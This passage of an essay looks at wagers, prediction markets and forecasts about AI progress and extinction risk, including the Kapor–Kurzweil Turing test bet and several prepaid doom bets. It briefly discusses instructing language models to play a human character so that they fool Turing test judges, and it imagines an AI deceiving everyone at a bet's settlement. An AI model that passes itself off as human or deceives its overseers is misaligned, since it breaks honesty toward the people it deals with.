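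In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) answered that machines would have bodies, real or virtual, and would learn by interacting with people. He thought scientists would reverse-engineer the brain, including its emotions, using technology that was doubling in power every year. Neither man predicted what happened next very well. Language models got a long way by training mostly on text, which counts against Kapor's point about books, but they owe little to brain scans.

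*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which put a committee of three in charge. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they appoint, take two seats and choose the third member together. The committee picks three judges and three human competitors whom the judges don't know. Each judge chats by text for two hours with the computer and two hours with each human, which makes 24 hours of interviews per trial. A session has at least three trials. The humans and the computer may invent life stories.

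At the end of a trial, each judge labels each of the four candidates human or machine and ranks them from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human, and its median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the human competitors.

Even these rules have a hole. They don't specify how many of the three trials the computer has to pass. Suppose each judge independently has a 30% chance of being fooled, and leave the ranking aside. The chance of fooling at least two judges out of three is

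3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 22%

With three trials, the computer has a 52% chance of passing at least one, a 12% chance of passing at least two and a 1% chance of passing all three. The committee has yet to fix how many it must pass, so a machine that judges catch 70% of the time could be slightly more likely than not to win the bet for Kurzweil, or almost certain to fail. The committee must also decide what happens if its members deadlock.

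Language models have already passed much shorter Turing tests. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people chat for five minutes with a human and an AI at the same time and then pick the human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a character, an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Without the character, its rate fell to 36%. The setup was much easier than the one in the bet:

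| | Kapor–Kurzweil rules | Jones and Bergen |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Three people the committee chooses | Students and paid online participants |
| Candidates | One computer and three humans | One computer and one human |
| Length | Two hours with each candidate | Five minutes for both together |
| Judge's task | Label and rank all four | Pick the human |

A longer version of the experiment, with 15-minute conversations, narrows the gap a little. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and Meta's LLaMa 56%. The judges mostly made small talk about daily life, opinions and feelings, roughly the topics on which Kapor expected machines to fail. But nobody tested experts as judges, and an expert with two hours could set traps that a student with five minutes wouldn't think of.

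A model could also fail for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Companies train their models to admit to being AI, and one trader commenting on Manifold's *AGI When?* argued that Kurzweil should lose under the literal terms because nobody would ever train a model to lie as well as the test requires. This seems too strong. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's release about the study, Jones called the test "a game about lying", and a page of instructions was enough to make the models good at it. LLaMa's weights are public, so a tester wouldn't need the developer's cooperation either. Keeping up a false life story for two hours is harder, though, and someone would have to work on getting a model to do it.

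A model can also fail a Turing test by being too capable. Judges in the experiments tended to take typos and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human, so a model that answers everything instantly and correctly is easy to identify. Some Manifold traders have discussed whether Kapor could fairly claim a win on those grounds, and he probably could. His essay was about impersonation, and Kurzweil himself wrote that an AI would have to surpass human intelligence to pass as human, because an invented history is harder to defend than a real one. But we would learn very little from such a win about whether machines can think as well as people. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) notes that researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago.

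Kurzweil's rules allow him, the other committee members or the Long Now Foundation to call a session at any time, with a computer of their choice. A committee member who calls one before the final session in 2029 has to raise the money for it. If no computer has passed by the end of 2029, Kapor wins, even if nobody entered a suitable one.

Kurzweil has not tried to claim an easy win. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?*, when the chatbot Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test in 2014, he posted a transcript to show how poor the chatbot was and predicted a long run of dubious claims. In September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he still stood by his forecast for 2029. He, Kapor and the foundation do not appear to have commented publicly on the bet itself this year.

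Forecasts of the result vary a good deal by source. The table combines the Metaculus question and the Manifold market from earlier with other Manifold prices from *AGI When?* and Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*.

| Date in 2025 | Platform | Chance that Kurzweil wins or an AI passes |
|---|---|---|
| April | Manifold | 58% |
| July | Manifold | 60% |
| October | Metaculus | 85% |
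| November | Manifold, two markets | 52% and 55% |

The Manifold markets agree fairly well, so the gap of about 30 points isn't just noise in one price. The rules could explain it, because the July market pays out for Kurzweil only if the foundation announces that he has won. If traders gave an 85% chance to a capable enough AI by 2029, and a 70% chance to such an AI taking the test and passing, they would arrive at about 60%.

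Forecasts on Metaculus may show the same thing. On a related question about when an AI would first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, the median answer was May 2029. That implies only a little over 50% by the end of 2029, far below the 85% on Barnett's question about the bet. The rules are a plausible explanation for the gap, but these numbers can't confirm it, because different people answered the two questions and some may not have looked at their forecasts for years.

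### A clear number that misses the point

The August 2026 growth bet avoids most of these problems by using an official statistic. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* specifies real GDP per person from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen have each put up $25,000 on MacAskill's side, against $200,000 from Andrew Ho and $40,000 from Moll.

GDP per person has to be 15% above its earlier peak, not just above its level a year before, which rules out rebounds. If it fell from 100 to 85 in a recession and was back at 100 a year later, it would have grown by almost 18%, but nobody would call that explosive growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* credits this clause to a post by Moll, whom the clause protects.

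MacAskill asked for his own clause, specifying that only humans count as people. Without it, if statisticians included AI systems in the population, output per "person" could fall while humans became much richer, and his side would lose.

Other clauses cover problems with the data. Statisticians revise GDP figures for years, so a result near the threshold could change more than once. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the bureau's third estimate of that quarter. Later revisions don't reopen a settled bet. If the bureau drops the series or the result is ambiguous for some other reason, a neutral arbiter decides.

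So it should be clear who has to pay, but perhaps much less clear who was right about AI. If GDP per person grew by 14% a year for the seven years to the end of 2033, Americans would be 2.5 times as rich, and MacAskill would lose. GDP also mostly counts what people pay for, so a free AI tutor or doctor adds little to it, however much good it does. It doesn't show who gets the income, and US figures don't cover the rest of the world. The winning condition doesn't mention AI, so growth from some other source would count in full.

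These omissions matter less to Moll and MacAskill than they might to others, because the two men were arguing about growth. Someone who thinks AI will transform science or politics before it shows up in GDP can learn little from the result. Barnett and Besiroglu's MATH milestone was an equally clear number, but it measured something easier than they had thought.

### How platforms deal with ambiguity

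Forecasting platforms have the same trouble with wording, and more questions to have it with. A well-known Metaculus question asks when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI. To avoid arguing about the phrase, it uses four tests that a single system must pass:

- a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest
- a score of at least 90% on a set of common-sense puzzles about what pronouns refer to
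- a score in the top quarter on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam
- exploring all 24 rooms of the old video game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play

This is more precise than "AGI 2027", but it has the other two problems. The Loebner Prize last took place in 2019, and no company has much reason to have its best model play Montezuma's Revenge. A system could be far more general than the question's author had in mind and still not count because nobody had given it all four tests.

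Manifold leaves more to human judgment. The criteria for *AGI When?* are a draft that may change "to better match the spirit of the question". The last year traders could choose was 2049, and they had to ask in the comments whether it also covered later years. One trader who had bet heavily on "after 2025" worried about losing everything if AGI came in 2051. In another of the site's Turing test markets, moderators may decide ambiguous cases by consensus or cancel the market.

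Cancelling an ambiguous market is fair to the traders, who get their money back, and Metaculus can likewise annul a question. But this distorts the record, because only questions with clear answers count towards anyone's score. The cases left out, where AI can do a task in some respects but not in others, are probably the most common.

### Fixed metrics or an arbiter

An arbiter can ask what the bettors meant, which helps most when AI develops in a way that nobody expected. For example, if a company trained a model on the exam used in a bet, a sensible arbiter would throw out the result, even though it would count under a fixed threshold.

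When a panel decides a bet, bettors have to predict its ruling as well as AI progress. Suppose Brundage was 95% sure that AI would manage eight of the ten tasks, and 90% sure that the panel would agree if it did. His chance of winning would be about 86%, ignoring the chance of a mistaken ruling in his favour. He would need 91% to break even, so he should turn the bet down despite being very confident about AI. An outside observer can't tell from the odds how much of a bettor's doubt is about AI and how much is about the panel.

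Judges also don't have to be neutral, or even human. Litt judged his own bet, which worked because he leaned towards his opponent, but few people would accept those terms from a stranger. *hurtling through 2026* used two AI models to judge a set of predictions about 2026. Their verdict on one was that an AI had probably already made a visual novel from a one-paragraph prompt, because games on sale were advertised as almost entirely AI-made. *hurtling through 2026* suggests that people probably did more of the work than the adverts implied, but that the prediction was probably achievable anyway. Better judges wouldn't have settled the question, because the prediction didn't make clear whether someone had to have made such a game or whether it only had to be possible.

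A fixed metric is usually the better choice for a bet meant as a forecast, because outsiders can see what the odds refer to. Using several metrics reduces the risk that the bet depends on one that turns out to be easy or irrelevant. An arbiter is still worth having for cases the terms don't cover, but the bettors should pick one before they know whom a ruling would help. The growth bet's terms are otherwise careful but postpone that choice.

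## Betting on a catastrophe that would prevent payment

Careful terms and a good arbiter don't help if the event in dispute would kill both bettors. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030, and Ben offers her odds of 20 to 1. Ann can never collect, even at these favorable odds, because she loses her stake if humanity survives and would be dead if she won. She should refuse the bet at any odds, so observers can't infer from her refusal how likely she thinks extinction is.

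### Markets on extinction

Prediction markets have the same problem. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* compared two Manifold markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. The price was 5% in the market created by a user called Martin Randall and 13% in the one created by Yudkowsky.

Anyone who buys "Yes" in Randall's market and holds it to the end can only lose. If traders cared only about winnings, the price would fall almost to zero, however great the danger. It hasn't, partly because "No" is unattractive too, since it ties up a trader's stake. When "Yes" trades at 5%, someone who buys "No" may wait years to turn 95 into 100. Scrooge McDuck, the pseudonymous creator of several Manifold markets on AI disasters, thinks extinction markets "trade more like opinion polls".

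Yudkowsky designed his market to avoid the problem. It closes without a result around the start of 2027, and traders keep any profit they have made by then from buying low and selling high. A pessimist can therefore profit if other people become more worried. But the price then depends on what traders expect other traders to think, with no outcome to correct it.

The different rules may explain the eight-point gap, or Yudkowsky's market may attract people who agree with him. The prices are also inconsistent. A trader on Manifold's market on extinction from any cause before 2030 remarked that its price was lower than that of Randall's market, which covers only extinction by AI. Extinction by AI would count in both markets, so the any-cause price should be at least as high.

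### Paying the pessimist first

In a prepaid bet, the person who expects no catastrophe pays first, and the pessimist repays the money with a premium if none occurs. Caplan made the best-known one with Yudkowsky in January 2017. He paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned AI" (roughly, AI that humans don't control) has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

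Under the bet's terms, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around" on the Earth's surface. He also wins if somebody deliberately uses an obedient AI to end the world, though he probably couldn't collect. If everything looks normal on the settlement date, the terms treat it as normal, even if an AI might be deceiving everyone. Yudkowsky's main heir takes on the debt if Yudkowsky leaves them more than $200.

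Caplan has in effect made a 13-year loan that doubles his money after inflation, a real return of 2^(1/13) − 1, or about 5.5% a year. He called the bet primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could double his money by investing elsewhere.

Let r be the real return he could get elsewhere and p the probability of doom. Without the bet, his $100 grows to 100(1 + r)^13. With it, he gets $200 with probability 1 − p. The two are equal when

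p = 1 − 100(1 + r)^13 / 200

The break-even probability of doom is 50% at a real return of zero, about 27% at 3% and about 6% at 5%. On average, Caplan gains if doom is less likely than that and Yudkowsky gains if it is more likely, assuming both face the same rate. So Yudkowsky's acceptance could mean he put the risk above 50%, or only above 6%. Someone with high-interest credit card debt might do well to take the $100 even if they were certain the world would survive.

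Yudkowsky also warned in a comment on Caplan's post that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo beating the champion Lee Sedol and the other against Donald Trump becoming president. Caplan kept winning his bets, so Yudkowsky bet against him in the half-joking hope that Caplan's winning streak would save the world.

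In 2008, another commenter made a different sort of prepaid bet with Yudkowsky, paying him $10 to receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives. This is closer to what the two sides disagree about, because Yudkowsky doesn't have to pay just because AI develops slowly. But if nobody builds such an AI, the bet never settles.

Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports the campaign group PauseAI, has taken the pessimist's side in two bets. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes the first. Vasco Grilo had donated mostly to AI safety but had come to favour animal welfare, and he wanted to increase what he could give to it. He gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of his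 choice. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) announced the second. Caplan paid Colbourn $250 and gets back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030.

| Bet | Length | Real interest per year | Break-even risk at 0% return | At 3% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky | 13 years | 5.5% | 50% | 27% | 6% |
| Grilo–Colbourn | 3 years 8 months | 21% | 50% | 44% | 40% |
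| Caplan–Colbourn | Under 4 years | At least 19% | 50% | At least 44% | At least 39% |

Each lender doubles his money, but interest has much less time to build up in the two short bets, so their odds imply roughly the same probability whatever return one assumes. Colbourn's stated views fit those odds fairly well. His median date for human extinction was a little after January 2028. Grilo put the risk at about one in ten million a year.

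The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo got a much cheaper loan through a bet about AGI rather than extinction. He received $1,000 and owes $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if the arbiter, Ramana Kumar, sees no convincing evidence of AGI in mid-2030. The lender was probably not betting for profit. If the lender could earn no real return elsewhere, the bet would break even at a 9% chance of AGI. At a real return of 3%, $1,000 would grow past $1,100 in under four years, so over a longer period the lender would earn more by investing the money, even if AGI were impossible.

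### Whether either side can gain

Extra money isn't much use to someone who expects to die soon. Caplan answers that the pessimist gets some spending money for the last days, but $100 or $250 doesn't buy much. Colbourn had a better reason to want the money, since he thought €10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do more good than €20,000 in 2028. That reason applies only to people who think they can reduce the danger by spending money.

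The pessimist must also be able to repay. If Colbourn set aside €20,000 to guarantee the payment, he would tie up twice what PauseAI received. One commenter told him he would do better to donate his own money instead of betting. Colbourn replied that he planned to keep about half his wealth for the long term anyway, because he thought he had about an even chance of surviving. He also expected his risky investments to more than double if the world survived. A pessimist without savings could instead agree to repay a year after the deadline and earn the money in that year.

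The lender risks default if the pessimist sets nothing aside, and someone who sincerely expects the end has little reason to save for afterwards. Colbourn considered offering his house as collateral, but he had heard that such a contract probably wouldn't be enforceable. Grilo calculated that he needed at least a 60% chance of payment, assuming a 5% real return, and he accepted the bet based on what he knew of Colbourn. Default risk changes the probability of doom that the odds imply. If Grilo had seen a 10% chance that a surviving Colbourn wouldn't pay, he would have needed the risk of doom to be below about 34%, not 40%.

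Ordinary loans may be cheaper than a prepaid bet. Another commenter estimated that Colbourn could borrow 10,000 and pay back about 15,000 four years later. Colbourn said he couldn't get a bank loan without a stable income, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10% and might rise above 15%. But he also said he mainly wanted to signal how seriously he took the danger. He had first hoped to bet against someone who dismissed it, and had offered to bet up to $250,000. If he was willing to pay for publicity, he might have accepted the same odds while thinking doom much less likely than 40%.

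Caplan argues that people who really believed in AI doom would borrow massively to enjoy their final years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. This is a poor test of sincerity, because someone who puts the risk at 20% would still see an 80% chance of having to live with the debt. Even Colbourn, who put the chance of doom at about 60%, objected to taking on debts he didn't intend to repay.

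### Betting on something else

Because extinction is hard to bet on, people bet on related events that would still allow the winner to collect. Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is about extreme economic change in either direction. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, the world's real output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000. The implied probability that Karnofsky wins is 1,000 / 6,000, or about 17%. Quadrupling output in 20 years would take growth of about 7% a year.

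Caplan judges the bet, and Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it plausible that output reached either level. Caplan must also try to count goods that official statistics miss, including anything that misaligned AI systems make for their own purposes. A win for Karnofsky would therefore show that something extreme had happened, but not whether it was good for people. If humans went extinct, the lower threshold would be met, but nobody would be left to pay.

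Other economic bets are even less directly about survival. The 2026 growth bet measures only a boom. In 2025 Grilo bet the superforecaster David Manheim $2,000 that US unemployment in 2027 would be below 8%. This bet tests whether many people lose their jobs, which an ordinary recession could also cause. AI could put many people out of work without threatening their lives, and a dangerous system might appear before unemployment rose much.

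A bet on policy may suit a pessimist better. Someone who thinks a moratorium on data centres would delay the catastrophe can bet that one will pass, and would then have longer to enjoy the winnings. But that extra time gives them a reason to pay more than the true odds justify, which would make the price a worse forecast of the moratorium. The stake is also a small reward for anyone who can block the moratorium. In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Fox suggests betting on milestones such as funding for AI safety research or a discussion of the "intelligence explosion" in Congress. Those milestones would measure attention to the danger rather than its size.

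A market on a smaller catastrophe would leave survivors to pay the bets, but it may exclude most of the risk. The Manifold market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* stood at 5%, with very few traders. One commenter objected that in most such cases AI would kill everyone, so the market could pay out only in the less likely case where AI killed half a billion people and Manifold kept running.

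In *Refuge Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed trading shelter tickets, which would stay valuable until just before a catastrophe. Each would give its holder a place in a well-stocked shelter on a given date, and a second kind of ticket would be for a matching holiday resort. Traders could buy either kind on condition that, say, the United States and Russia had just broken off relations. Both prices would rise with the chance of a break, but only the shelter ticket would gain from the chance of a disaster afterwards. Fox points out that this works only if a shelter would help, the holder could reach it and the staff still honoured tickets. If people feared an AI that could kill everyone in the shelters too, shelter tickets might even lose value as the danger grew.

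Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked for evidence of expectations about AI in real interest rates. If people expected AI to bring either extinction or great wealth soon, they would save less, and rates would rise. Rates over 30 to 50 years were low, so either investors expected no such change or the market was badly wrong. But like Ann, an investor who foresees extinction can't expect to enjoy the profit from correcting the market, so rates might not move much until tens of millions of ordinary savers changed their plans. Even then, high rates wouldn't show whether people expected extinction or wealth.

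### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing good forecasters into separate groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. The scores do not depend on the event, so the organisers can calculate them immediately, even for a question about 2100. A forecaster who expects the other group to be careful and honest should try to find the right answer, because the other group will probably give it.

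This depends heavily on what people expect of each other. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, or all say 500 million after serious modelling, and in either case none of them would gain by changing their answer. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the work, and expects careful work to lead to the same answer, only the second outcome is stable.

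They also tested the method on 1,284 online participants, who forecast things such as Covid cases and oil prices less than four weeks ahead. People asked to match a panel of superforecasters were about as accurate on the main measure as people rewarded for being right, and slightly worse on a second measure. Both groups beat a control group with no reward for accuracy. But forecasters have plenty of data on next month's oil price and none on human extinction. A group can also share a blind spot, as the tournament's superforecasters did on AI progress, and reciprocal scoring would then reward people for sharing it.

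The 2022 tournament used the method for its questions about years after 2030. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000. For extinction by 2030, the median was 0.0001% among superforecasters and 0.02% among AI experts. Randall's Manifold market, at 5%, was 50,000 times the superforecasters' figure. AI advanced quickly between the two forecasts, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

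Forecasters with better reciprocal scores tended to see less danger. Among the top fifth, the median for 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, of whom there were only five. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had discussed forecasts together at length. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that people very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. That would have lowered their reciprocal scores, but someone can misjudge other people's opinions and still be right about AI.

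The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant, between participants' accuracy on short-run questions with known answers and their estimates of long-run risk. That accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% to the experts' 3%, or vice versa.

The choice of participants and the wording of the questions may matter more. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. In a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on people used to probabilities,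 but even a much smaller effect could exceed the eightfold gap between superforecasters and experts. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030, when researchers can check whether forecasters who were more accurate over eight years tended to give higher or lower estimates of the risk by 2100.
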